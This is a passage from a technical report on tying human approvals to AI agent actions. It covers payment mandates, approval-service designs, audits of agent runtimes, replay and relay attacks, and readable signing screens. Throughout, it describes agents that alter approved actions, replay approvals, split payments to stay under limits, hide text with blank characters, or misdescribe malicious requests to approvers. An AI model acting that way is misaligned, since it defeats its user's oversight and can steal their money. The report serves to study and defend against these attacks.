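The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a similar principle to shopping. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. The transfer was announced on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Google says in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that one reason was to make the protocol independent of any one platform. A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa now develops specifications for agents' purchases. Kodathala and colleagues tested version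 0.2, the same version as the published specification.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed statements called mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant what the customer agreed to buy, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies what she agreed to pay. The merchant first signs the contents of the basket, and both mandates contain the hash of that signed basket. If the merchant changes the price, the hash changes and neither mandate matches the new basket. A thief who steals a payment mandate can't use it for a different basket.

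The customer approves the mandates on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. AP2 allows the mandates to be signed with her own key or, on her behalf, by the company that provides the agent. If the company signs, the mandate proves only that the company vouches for her consent.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also recommends a different solution to the encoding problem, which is to pass around and store the exact encoded text so that nobody has to reconstruct it before hashing. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which contains the rules for using AP2 within the shopping protocol UCP, also requires JCS.

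But the documentation is inconsistent about units. Its rules require a permitted price range to be in whole cents, but the accompanying example sets a maximum of 100.50 dollars. The budget limit has no stated unit. Two programmers could interpret the same signed limit as amounts that differ by a factor of a hundred, and checking the signature would not reveal the discrepancy.

### Standing permissions

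Dana may not want to approve each small payment to a supplier she uses every week. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval prompts, lists "always allow" among the options agents offer. If Dana chooses that option and it covers the whole payment tool, she has approved payments to anyone.

ASU offers an "allow similar" box instead. Ticking it creates a grant that fixes every argument at the value Dana has just approved, except in fields the grant explicitly leaves open. Only amounts, up to a cap, and free text, up to a maximum length, can be left open. Recipients, account numbers, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. The service writes the grant, so the agent cannot choose its terms, and Dana's signature covers it through the $g$ in the challenge.

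An amount is safe to leave open because a cap limits the damage. If a grant allows $n$ payments of up to $a$ each and a total of $T$, the agent can spend at most

$$\min(n \cdot a,\; T).$$

Approving twelve payments of up to 5,000 euros each, with a total limit of 20,000 euros, therefore puts at most 20,000 euros at risk, all of it going to a supplier Dana chose. A numerical limit doesn't work for account numbers, because a number within the limit could still belong to a thief. Free text is also harder to limit safely. A payment's reference line can do little harm, but an email to an approved recipient can contain a confidential file or a false instruction even if its length is limited.

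AP2's counterpart to the grant is the open mandate. The customer signs the agent's public key together with a set of limits, such as permitted merchants or items, a price range, a budget or a date. The agent later signs a closed mandate for one purchase within those limits. In the documentation's example, the customer lets her agent spend up to 200 dollars on one model of sneaker from one merchant within an hour. If a checker doesn't recognise a limit, it must refuse the purchase. In *Agent Authenticator*, the person similarly signs a mandate for the agent, and the agent can pass on only a narrower version to another agent.

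Kodathala and colleagues tried to make payments to a payee or in a currency that AP2's limits didn't allow, and its checks rejected every attempt. The budget limit was weaker because the reference code relies on the developer to keep the running total that the specification requires. Without that total, two payments that are each below the budget both go through, even if together they exceed it.

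Grants also make a careless approval more harmful. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that tried to use a permission for status emails to reach a new recipient. When the simulated approver missed the changed recipient 20% of the time, offering the grant cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero. When the approver instead approved without reading 30% of the time, offering the grant raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because each careless approval of a grant also covered later uses.

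### How agent runtimes handle approved actions

Developers usually build agents with a runtime, a software library that runs the model's tool calls and can pause for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes to see whether an action could change between approval and execution, not counting changes the approver made deliberately. They replaced the model with a simple stand-in so that the model's behaviour couldn't affect the results. A runtime failed if another party could change the action through the runtime's ordinary interfaces, and partly passed if doing so required write access to the runtime's stored data.

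They could measure this in eight of the ten. The other two were smolagents, which has no built-in approval step, and OpenClaw, whose code they reviewed but did not run.

| Runtime | Does the approved action stay fixed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | It ties each call to one canonical version and rejects a different one |
| AutoGen, code approval | Yes | It runs exactly the code that the person approved |
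| MCP Python SDK | Yes | The arguments stay on the server |
| Google ADK | Partly | It rejects mismatched confirmations but trusts its stored session |
| LangGraph | No | It doesn't fix the arguments at approval |
| Agno | No | It doesn't fix the arguments at approval |
| Pydantic AI | No | It trusts a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI, check before a tool call | No, low severity | Later code can still alter the arguments |

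The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. An MCP server keeps the arguments fixed, but the form it can send to a user is for general-purpose questions, and nothing ties the answer to a particular action.

The fault in Agno was already public, but the published warning covered only versions up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues found it again in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the latest release they tested. They also concluded from reading the runtimes' interfaces that none of the ten produces a signed approval that an outsider could check. An approval is generally an unsigned entry in the run's data.

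These results cover only the runtimes' standard approval features. A careful developer can add the missing protection, and could also require approval on Dana's phone before any of these runtimes acts. The audit has no results for Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, because Kodathala and colleagues wrote test procedures for them but didn't run them.

### Trials and a machine-checked proof

To find out what binding contributes, Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials on nine versions of their service. Each weaker version lacked particular protections. They judged success by what appeared in a mock ledger and ignored the agent's own reports.

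When an approval covered only the session, four attacks succeeded every time: changing the action after approval, using the approval twice, stretching a permission, and redirecting a file link after approval. All four failed every time against ASU. One-time codes did not protect against a changed action or a redirected link.

Kodathala and colleagues say they expected this result, and their trials are closer to a software test than a discovery. The approvers were all simulated, but that matters little when an action is changed after approval, because the person has already answered. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) reports a much smaller test of the same mechanism for coding agents. The prototype refused all three substituted actions because their hashes didn't match those of the approved actions. Weng also calls this a demonstration of correctness. The protection holds only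 if the agent can act only through the checking software, which the prototype assumes but doesn't enforce.

Trials cover only the attacks somebody thought of. Kodathala and colleagues therefore also modelled ASU in Tamarin, the protocol-analysis program that Basin and colleagues used. In the model, the agent chooses every request, sees everything the service returns, sees every signature, and can run any number of sessions. Tamarin verified that if an action runs under an approval, the person approved that action beforehand. The proof rests on three assumptions:

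- **The person reads the trusted text.** She decides from the details that the service generates, and not from the agent's explanation.
- **Enrolment is closed.** Only the person who holds the device can register its first key.
- **The page is honest.** It shows the same action whose challenge it passes to the authenticator.

The result depends on every one of these conditions. If the person relies on the agent's explanation, the agent can describe a payment of 5 to Alice while requesting 500 for an attacker. If enrolment is open, the agent can register its own key. If the page is malicious, it can show one action and obtain a signature for another, since a passkey authenticator doesn't display the challenge it signs.

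Tamarin can prove the earlier key-level claim, that Dana's authenticator signed this digest for this approval, by assuming only closed enrolment, so this claim still holds if the other two assumptions fail. Proving the stronger claim that Dana approved the payment requires all three.

The proof covers only the protocol, not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement it. It assumes that different actions produce different text on the page, which the team checks with automated tests. It does not cover free text that a grant leaves open.

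### When the same request has a different effect

Suppose the canonical form identifies the payee as "supplier 118" and the bank details are in a separate file. If someone changes that file after Dana approves, the digest still matches and the money goes to a different account. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. The same problem can occur when a database query returns new rows or a default setting changes. The proposed remedy, EffectGuard, does a dry run of risky actions so that the person approves the effect. For Dana's payment, the service should look up the account number before it computes the digest.

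An approval can become outdated even when the payment itself stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves an invoice payment, after which the firm blocks the vendor. EffectMatch, the system the paper describes, ties each approval to the state of the relevant records as well as to the action, so the old approval stops working. Users will probably face more repeated requests, since a harmless edit to a record could also cancel an approval.

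Approval is harder to tie to a computer command than to a payment. The hash of a command that runs the script `deploy.py` covers the script's name but not its contents. Consent integrity, as Weng defines it, requires that the approved action is the one that runs and that trusted software shows the person what the action really does. Weng's prototype therefore reads the script and looks for effects such as sending data over the network or deleting files. Any action it can't classify is supposed to go to the person with a warning.

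Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary programs. The prototype identified a specific danger in 405, flagged 792 as impossible to inspect, and let 133 (10%) through without asking for approval. All 133 used programs on its trusted list. A shorter list would catch more, but the prototype already marked 87% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect. Someone who approves a command marked this way approves an exact string of characters without learning what it will do.

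Approving actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up across them. In the trials by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent split a 500-dollar payment into ten payments of 50, each too small to need approval. Every attempt succeeded until they set a limit on the combined total, which blocked all later attempts. By default, ASU requires new approval after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes, and no grant can override this.

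A spending limit doesn't help when the steps are of different kinds, such as reading a confidential file and later emailing a summary to a client. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that tracks where data came from and shows the person what workflow the next action would complete. Using its monitor as a gate sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects agents carried out.

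## Making an approval fresh and usable only once

Suppose Dana approves a payment of 4,800 euros to the supplier in March, and her agent keeps a copy of the signed approval. In April the agent sends the copy to the service. The amount, payee and account number haven't changed, so the digest is the same and the signature still verifies. A service that checks nothing else pays the supplier twice. This is a replay, and the agent can do it without forging or altering anything.

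The security proof from *I-HITL* allows this replay because its definition requires only that the human approved the message at some point, which is still true in April. Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore replay. They suggest that a service that needs a new approval for a repeated action should add a nonce, a value it uses only once, to the message.

### Random challenges

The usual nonce is a random challenge, like the one passkeys sign. A request made in April has a different challenge from one made in March, so the March signature isn't valid for the April request.

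W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the current draft of the WebAuthn standard, requires the service to generate challenges randomly on a computer it trusts and to check that the response contains the challenge it sent. It recommends that challenges be at least 16 bytes long. A challenge should stay valid for about as long as the prompt may stay open, which is five minutes in the sample code.

The service therefore has to keep a record of open challenges. In a 2023 discussion of the standard, Lundberg, one of its editors, said server memory was probably the least error-prone place to keep them. A server that stores nothing can instead give the browser a signed token containing the challenge and an expiry time, then check the token when it comes back. But the token proves only that the challenge is recent. Until it expires, the agent can submit the same token and signature repeatedly, unless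 the server records that they have been accepted.

A guessable challenge allows "pre-play", in which an attacker collects answers in advance and uses them later. Duboucher made this point in reply to another participant in that discussion, who thought that challenges only had to be different from one another, not random. If the service numbered its challenges in order, an agent that saw number 5017 could get Dana's security key to sign number 5018 while she thought she was logging in to something else.

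Random challenges could repeat by chance, but 128 bits make this very unlikely. For $k$ random draws from $N$ possible values, the probability of any repeat is about $k^2/2N$. With a trillion challenges and $N = 2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$, that gives

$$\frac{(10^{12})^2}{2 \times 3.4 \times 10^{38}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-15}.$$

A service that issued a thousand challenges a second would take about 32 years to issue a trillion. The calculation assumes a sound random number generator, and a faulty one is much more likely to cause repeats than chance is.

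### Timestamps and six-digit codes

A device can use the current time in place of a challenge, so the service does not have to send anything first. The device's clock and the service's clock must then roughly agree, and the service has to decide how old an approval it will accept.

An authenticator app and the service it logs in to share a secret, and both compute a six-digit code from that secret and the number of 30-second steps since the start of 1970. *TOTP* (M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues, 2011), the specification for these codes, explains that the service can't tell exactly when the app generated a code, so it may have to check earlier steps too. If the service accepts the current step and the two before it, a code can be up to about 89 seconds old. The specification recommends allowing at most one extra step for network delay alone.

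The timestamp doesn't stop a replay within those 89 seconds. M'Raihi and colleagues therefore forbid a service to accept a code again after it has worked once, so even a clock-based system has to store some record of used codes. SecureAuth, which sells login software, documents an example in which the server tolerates a five-minute time difference and stores used codes for five and a half minutes. Some developers have left out this safeguard. A bug report on Fedora Hosted, a site for open-source projects, describes a system that accepted the same code for a password reset and then for a login.

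Six digits are also few enough to guess. If the service accepts three codes out of a million and allows five tries, the agent succeeds with probability

$$5 \times \frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{15}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

That may be acceptable for a single payment. But if the agent gets five new tries with every payment request it files, then over ten thousand requests its chance of at least one success is

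$$1 - (1 - 0.000015)^{10{,}000} \approx 14\%.$$

The service should therefore count wrong codes per account, and not start again from zero with each request.

### Counters

A counter needs neither a clock nor a challenge. The device increases a stored number with each approval, and the service accepts only a number higher than the last one it accepted. But a counter puts approvals in order without dating them, so an approval that Dana's device signed in March with the number 42 could still be valid months later if the service hasn't yet accepted 42 or a higher number.

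Some hardware tokens show a new counter-based code each time the user presses a button. People sometimes press the button without using the code, so the service has to accept later codes too. By default, Radiator Software's login server checks the current counter value and the next ten. With eleven codes valid at once, an attacker who gets five guesses has a 55 in a million chance of success.

WebAuthn also has a signature counter, but it is meant to help services detect copied authenticators. W3C recommends the counter without requiring it, and an authenticator that doesn't have one always reports zero. Suppose the service has stored 41 for Dana, and a thief has copied her key along with the counter. The thief signs first and reports 42, which the service accepts. When Dana next approves a payment, her device also reports 42, so the service gets its warning on the genuine approval. If Dana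 never signs again, the thief's counter keeps rising and the service gets no warning. W3C points out that a service can't tell from a mismatch whether the clone or the original signed, and that a malfunction or messages arriving out of order can also cause one.

### Marking an approval as used

The service can give each approval an expiry time, which limits how long an unused approval can be misused, and can keep a record of the approvals it has used. It has to check that an approval is unused and mark it as used in a single step. Otherwise the agent could send two copies at the same moment, and two server processes could both find the approval unused and make the payment twice.

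Databases solve this with a single instruction, roughly "change this approval from *approved* to *used*, provided it is still *approved*". Only one of the two processes can succeed. ASU, the approval service that Kodathala and colleagues built, does this before it makes a payment. They proved in their Tamarin model that each approval leads to at most one execution. The proof needs no assumptions about what Dana reads, how she enrolled or whether the page is trustworthy. When they removed this step from the model, single use was the only main property that failed. The model has no expiry times, so the proof doesn't limit how long after the approval the payment may run.

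A payment also involves the bank's database, which the service can't update in the same instruction. If the service marks the approval as used and then crashes before sending the order, the supplier gets nothing and Dana has to approve again. If it sends the order first and crashes before marking the approval, it may pay a second time when it restarts. The first mistake costs less, but the service can avoid both if it gives each order a unique reference and the bank ignores a second order with the same reference. The service can then safely resend the order after a crash.

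Blackburn and colleagues put the check as close to the payment as they can. Their system issues a short-lived credential for one exact transaction, and the software that connects to the payment network uses up the credential as it commits the payment. The system also reserves the money against Dana's spending limit before issuing the credential. Otherwise, two payments with separate valid approvals could both pass the check against the same remaining balance.

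### How a restored backup revives an approval

All of this relies on the service remembering what it has done. Imagine the following evening:

- At 17:55 Dana approves the payment.
- At 18:00 the service backs up its database, with the approval marked as *approved*.
- At 18:05 the service pays and changes the mark to *used*.
- At 19:00 a disk fails, and an administrator restores the 18:00 backup.

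The database now lists an approved payment that nobody has made. If the agent asks again, the service pays again, and every check passes.

Agent runtimes create the same problem on a smaller scale, because many save a task's state so that it can resume after an interruption. In their audit, Kodathala and colleagues rolled saved tasks back to a point before the action and resumed them. The OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI all ran the approved action twice. The OpenAI SDK had passed their test for keeping the approved action fixed, so the second action matched what the person had approved, but the person had approved it only once. They attribute the repeats to approvals that have no nonce or expiry of their own. Two older releases of Agno repeated the action even without a rollback. The approval gates in CrewAI and AutoGen avoided the problem by requiring a new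 approval for every call.

A short expiry time would have been enough in Dana's case. If approvals expire after ten minutes, the one from 17:55 is no longer valid when the administrator restores the backup at 19:00. The service could also cancel every open approval after a restore, though it would then have to ask some people twice. A more durable solution is to keep the record of used approvals somewhere a restore can't change, such as the bank's list of order references.

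### When the person decided, when the device signed, when the action ran

If the service issues a challenge at 14:00 and gets it back in a signed response at 14:02, the device must have signed between those times. The service has to use its own clock for this, because the basic data that a WebAuthn authenticator signs doesn't include the time.

Dana's decision may be older than her signature. If she reviews twenty invoices in the morning and taps through the prompts after lunch, every signature is fresh, but she decided hours earlier. The payment may also run much later than 14:02, for instance if the service holds it for an overnight batch. By then the supplier's details may have changed, as in the cases of stale consent, or Dana may no longer have the authority to approve the payment.

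The design by Blackburn and colleagues checks again just before payment that the approver still has the authority and that the other conditions still hold. A recent stored answer may be enough for a routine payment, while a riskier one can require a live lookup. If a payment has a good reason to wait, such as rent due at the end of the month, Dana can approve an order that states the payment date, and the service can repeat the checks on that day.

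Attackers exploited a long gap between signing and execution in the theft from Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency trading platform on the Solana blockchain, on 1 April 2026. According to BlockSec (2026), a blockchain security firm, they took about 285 million dollars. Any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could approve an administrative change. The attackers induced two members to sign, in advance, transactions that handed over control of the platform. Blockaid, another security firm, dates one of these signatures to 30 March, about two days before the attackers used it.

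An ordinary Solana transaction would have expired long before that, since the normal limit is roughly 90 seconds according to *Drift Protocol Exploit*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The attackers used a Solana feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid until somebody submits it. Eiderman's *Drift Protocol Hack using Solana Durable Nonces* quotes a Drift statement describing the same method. The durable nonce still prevented a transaction from running twice, but it "did not limit the time between signing and execution.

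Attestations, like approvals, go out of date. An attestation describes a phone at the time the phone or its manufacturer measured it, and an attacker may take over the operating system afterwards. For Countersign on Android, Breckenridge and colleagues give the period of uncertainty as the time since the phone last started, because the underlying check runs only at startup. On an iPhone, it is the time since enrolment. If Dana enrolled her iPhone in January, the attestation behind an approval in December is eleven months old, even if the challenge is fresh.

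### Relaying a fresh answer

In the late 1980s the cryptographer Yvo Desmedt described an attack he called mafia fraud. A customer pays for dinner in a restaurant run by criminals, using a card that answers challenges. Across town, an accomplice is buying diamonds. The jeweller's terminal sends a challenge to the accomplice's fake card, which forwards it to the restaurant. The customer's real card answers, and the accomplice passes the answer back to the jeweller. The terminal accepts the answer because it is fresh and has not been used before, and the customer pays for the diamonds.

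An agent can do this to Dana with a six-digit code. It asks her for the code in its chat, saying it needs to reconnect her calendar, and enters it on the payment page a few seconds later. The service accepts the code because it is valid and has not been used before.

The agent gains much less from relaying when Dana's phone displays the payment and signs only what it displays. The agent then only delivers the message, as in the protocols that Breckenridge and colleagues proved secure. A security key without a screen has the same problem as the card in the restaurant, because its owner can't see what the answer is for.

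W3C treats physical closeness as a strength of such keys because an attacker has to be within range to use one that works only over USB or Bluetooth. An authenticator that accepts requests from far away loses this protection even if it requires a touch, because attackers can trick its owner into approving a request the owner didn't start. But Dana plugs her key into the computer the agent controls, so the agent is already within range. Passkeys also resist relays through fake websites because the browser identifies the requesting site to the authenticator. That protection fails if the agent controls the browser, because the agent can then make it report any site.

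### Why timing the answer rarely helps

Relaying takes time, and in 1993 Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed measuring it. In their method, called distance bounding, a verifier such as the jeweller's terminal checks how far away the card is:

1. The card picks a string of secret random bits and sends the terminal a commitment, a value that fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The terminal sends one random bit and starts a clock.
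3. The card compares that bit with its next secret bit and immediately returns 0 if they match or 1 if they don't.
4. The terminal stops the clock, and the two repeat the exchange many times.
5. The card reveals its secret bits and signs the whole exchange.

The accomplice can either forward each bit to the restaurant, which makes the answers late, or guess the answers. Each guess is right half the time, so the chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is $1/2^{20}$, about one in a million.

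No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 metres in a microsecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so a round trip of $\Delta t$, after subtracting the card's own processing time, means that the card is at most

$$d = \frac{c \, \Delta t}{2}$$

away. One microsecond corresponds to about 150 metres. If the restaurant is three kilometres from the jeweller, relaying adds at least 20 microseconds, which suitable hardware can easily detect.

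Over the internet, delays routinely vary by several milliseconds, and each millisecond corresponds to 150 kilometres. A service that allowed 100 milliseconds for a phone on a mobile network could conclude only that the phone was within 15,000 kilometres, a range that covers most of the Earth's surface. A tighter limit would mostly reject people with slow connections. Dana may also properly approve a payment from a train or a hotel, so the service has no fixed location where it should expect her phone to be.

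The method works better when the verifier is close to the device, as with a door lock or a car. Dana's firm could install a terminal in its office that measures the distance to her phone and signs the result for the service. The measurement would not show who was holding the phone, and that person might be answering on the agent's behalf. The service would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the terminal or moved it out of the office.

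## Showing the person what will really happen

A passkey signs a challenge without displaying it, so Dana's screen can show one payment while she gives a fresh, valid signature for another.

Engineers call the missing property "what you see is what you sign". Let $\mathrm{Show}(a)$ be the text on the screen when the device is about to sign the action $a$. Trusted software must compute this text from the action itself, not from anybody's description of it. Different actions must also produce different text:

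$$\mathrm{Show}(a) = \mathrm{Show}(b) \;\Rightarrow\; a = b.$$

Kodathala and colleagues call the summary that the person sees an approval card, and they require it to meet both requirements. The agent may add an explanation, but only in a box marked as untrusted. Dana still has to read the card, understand it and compare it with what she meant to approve.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, Ben Zhou, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and two other executives had to approve a routine transfer between two of the company's accounts, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer. Bybit required several signatures so that no single person could move the money. Half an hour after Zhou signed, his chief financial officer called to say that all the ether, the currency in the account, was gone. In *North Korea Responsible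 for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI blamed North Korea and put the loss at about 1.5 billion dollars.

Bybit's executives reviewed transactions on a web page run by Safe, a wallet provider, and signed them with Ledger hardware wallets. The security firm CertiK reports that the page displayed a legitimate transfer while the Ledger received different data. The attackers obtained three valid signatures on a transaction that replaced the program controlling the account with their own. Bybit (2025) said the same day that the attack had "masked the signing interface".

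Most of the checks in the previous sections would have passed. Nobody forged or replayed a signature, and the blockchain ran exactly the transaction the executives had signed. The three signers were real people, but they were mistaken about what they were signing.

A trusted display doesn't protect people who base their decision on another screen. The Ledger wallets had screens of their own. According to Cyfrin, which runs training courses on blockchain security, Zhou checked the web address and the destination on Safe's page, and both looked right. He admitted that he "didn't check fully" the details on his Ledger. An investigator at the analytics firm Chainalysis gave a similar account of the signers in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

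Requiring three signers also protected Bybit less than three independent checks would have. The signers saw the same false transaction on the same web page, so whatever misled the first was likely to mislead the others. If each signer independently missed one false request in ten, all three would miss only one in a thousand. A firm that wants two approvers to check each other should have them read the request through separate software.

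### Who writes the words on the screen

Somebody has to write the text of an approval request, and software or hardware has to display it. At Bybit, Safe's page did both. *How North Korea cracked Bybit's crypto safe to steal $1.5 billion* (Weiss, 2025) reports that Bybit and Safe had no formal business relationship, because Safe's software is open source. The main remedies divide these two jobs differently.

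| Remedy | Who writes the words | What draws them |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation device with its own screen | The service, or the device's software working from the transaction | The device |
| Android Protected Confirmation | The app asking for approval | The phone's secure hardware |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | The website, which supplies the payee and amount | The browser |
| ERC-7730 | Usually the developers of the program being called, who write a template | The wallet, which fills in the values |

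A device with its own screen works best when it signs the text it displays, as the Countersign app from Breckenridge and colleagues does, because the service can then check that text against the payment it is about to make. But a device that signs a blockchain transaction has to translate computer code into words, and if it can't, its owner may see only the code.

Google introduced Android Protected Confirmation in 2018. An app gave the phone a short text, such as "Pay 4,800 euros to Supplier 118". Secure hardware took control of the screen, displayed the text, waited for the owner to press a physical button and then signed the text. An attacker who controlled Android could neither change the words nor press the button. A dishonest app could ask Dana to confirm 4,800 euros, but it couldn't use that signature for a payment of 48,000, because the service would see "4,800" in the signed text.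 The signature also covered extra data that the phone didn't display, which services used for challenges. If a service put the account number there, the owner would approve it without seeing it.

Breckenridge and colleagues report that Google deprecated the feature because of low adoption and high maintenance costs. Manufacturers didn't have to support it, so an app that used it also needed another way to ask for approval on phones without it.

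Secure Payment Confirmation is a web standard that extends passkeys to payments. A merchant's or bank's website gives the browser the payee, the amount and the card or account to charge. The browser shows these in its own window and adds them to the data that the authenticator signs. The bank can then compare the signed details with the order. This stops a dishonest website from displaying one amount and getting a signature for another. It doesn't stop an agent that controls the browser, so Dana would need to confirm the payment on a phone the agent can't reach. The standard also has no fields for actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

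ERC-7730 is a proposed standard for making transactions on Ethereum, the blockchain Bybit was using, readable on hardware wallets. Suppose Dana sends 4,800 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Her wallet receives the code `a9059cbb`, which means "transfer", followed by the recipient's address and `11e1a3000`, which is the amount in millionths of a USDC (4,800,000,000) written in hexadecimal. An ERC-7730 file defines what each part means, so the wallet can show "Send 4,800 USDC" and the recipient. The developers of the program that carries out the transaction usually write the file, and the wallet's maker decides which files to accept.

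The file can be wrong even when the transaction data is right. If it made the wallet assume eight decimal places instead of six, the screen would show 48 USDC instead of 4,800. The signature wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the wallet signs the transaction, not the words on its screen. Still, a correct description would have given Bybit's signers a chance to see that they were replacing the account's controlling program. Approving a transaction without being able to tell what it does is called blind signing. The EthCC talk *Clear Sign All The Things*, which proposes readable signing in wallets, calls it the main threat to Ethereum users.

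### How a request can still mislead

A screen beyond the agent's control can still carry text that the agent wrote. Kodathala and colleagues tested the form that an MCP server can send to a user. They hid 400 blank Braille characters in a message. These take up space without showing anything, so an attacker can use them to push the harmful part of a request off the screen. The message reached the user's software unchanged. In another test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical forms, and both payments ran after the form was accepted. (MCP's specification tells developers to use a different method for sensitive requests.)

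AP2's sample card has a similar weakness. It shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, but the mandate identifies the payee by a separate ID, so two payees can look the same to the customer.

ASU's card follows stricter rules:

- It lists every recipient in the title, so that the agent can't hide one in a blind copy.
- It replaces long runs of blank characters with a count, and marks other characters that could hide or reorder text.
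- It keeps field names chosen by the agent apart from its own labels, because an agent could otherwise name a field "Verified".
- It puts quotation marks around text, so that the word "true" looks different from a yes-or-no setting.
- It flags commands that contain a program to run.

In one example, the agent put 3,000 blank characters before a command to download and run a program. The card still showed the command, along with the number of blank characters and a warning.

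Leaving out details makes attacks easier. Kodathala and colleagues compared their full card with one showing only the amount and the payee, the two items that European payment rules require. They tested both on a simulated person who sometimes overlooked differences. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the short card and 6% with the full one. The short card didn't show, for example, an email's body or an extra recipient.

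### Experiments with simulated approvers and language models

Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of a trustworthy card by replaying tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents. They built 609 cases, each combining an ordinary task with a malicious instruction. The agent requested the malicious action but described it as the action the user wanted. A simulated approver compared the displayed request with the task and refused if the two didn't match.

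The attack succeeded in 54% of cases when the agent wrote the card, but in 3% (95% confidence interval 0 to 11%) when trusted code wrote it from the actual request. The remaining successes all involved actions that the service allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

The size of this fall depends on how the simulated approver makes decisions. Kodathala and colleagues describe this approver as better than any person, since it compares the whole card with the one the task should produce. They also simulated an approver that believes the agent's explanation whenever it appears. The trustworthy card made no difference for this second approver. Attacks still succeeded 54% of the time, because the card included a box for the explanation. Removing the box reduced the figure to 5%. A warning that the explanation is untrusted may not be enough for someone who reads only the explanation.

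In a separate experiment, 15 language models from nine companies acted as approvers, a job that some agent systems already give to a model. The models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, each shown in three forms: the agent's description alone, the trustworthy card with the agent's explanation, and the card alone. With repeated trials, this produced 6,120 decisions.

The models caught 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, which didn't mention the copy, but refused it when they read the card, which listed both recipients. Unlike the simulated approver that believed the agent, the models did about as well with the explanation box as without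 it.

The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, whereas they refused none when shown the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from the test materials. Kodathala and colleagues had used placeholders such as "&lt;report placeholder&gt;" instead of real content, and the card displayed them. The placeholder was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the improvement in catching attacks. Even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the models would have caught 92% of attacks.

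Moving the card to a second device made no measurable difference. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU, which uses a phone, with the same card on the agent's own computer. The results matched in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version offered standing permissions. But none of the experiments compromised the computer's display, so the card there was as trustworthy as the one on the phone. The difference between the two screens was decisive at Bybit, where attackers had altered the page. The phone also provides a signature that an outsider can check, but these tests didn't measure that benefit.

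No human took part in any of these experiments. Kodathala and colleagues assumed the rates at which the simulated approvers missed details, and language models read every word of a short card, which a busy finance officer may not do.

### What people notice

Banks faced this problem before AI agents existed. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) studied online banking systems that asked customers to confirm each transaction through a separate channel. They concluded that this confirmation step stopped some attacks but left customers open to other obvious ones, and they expected criminals to exploit the remaining weaknesses soon.

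*Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?* (Haupert and Gabert, 2019) describes an experiment in which 100 online banking customers were asked to pay two invoices using their usual confirmation method. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the payee's account number and showed the false details on the web page that asked for the confirmation code. Most customers didn't check the transaction at all, and many others checked it against the web page instead of the original invoice.

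For those customers, the false account number on the confirmation device matched the false number on the page. The device correctly displayed the transaction it was about to approve, but that only helps if the person has something reliable to compare it with. Dana's agent can create the same problem by altering the invoice she sees on her computer. She should get the account number from the supplier by another route, or the service could compare it with the firm's supplier records. ASU's card helps somewhat by flagging recipients that the user hasn't paid or written to before.

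A bank can also leave the details off the web page, so that the customer has to go back to the invoice. Haupert and Gabert found in April 2019 that the German savings bank Sparkasse Nürnberg did this for customers with a card reader, but displayed the full details to customers who received codes by text message or app.

Participants with a technical background, and those who had used several confirmation methods, were less likely to fall for the attack. But even experienced users don't check everything. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 cryptocurrency users, most of whom had used wallets for over a year. In the survey, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but few looked at details such as when a permission would expire. About two-thirds mainly trusted a familiar wallet or brand, and about a third relied on contract data they could verify.

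Qin and Duan then tested whether clearer wording helps. They gave experienced wallet users six simulated requests each. One group saw a standard wallet screen, which often showed raw data. The other saw the same screen with a plain-language explanation and a coloured risk label.

| Request | Signed with standard screen | Signed with explanation and risk label |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace (low risk) | 61.5% | 86.3% |
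| Create a digital collectible (low risk) | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organisation (medium risk) | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move or exchange tokens (medium risk) | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Let a program spend without limit (high risk) | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request (high risk) | 32.7% | 17.7% |

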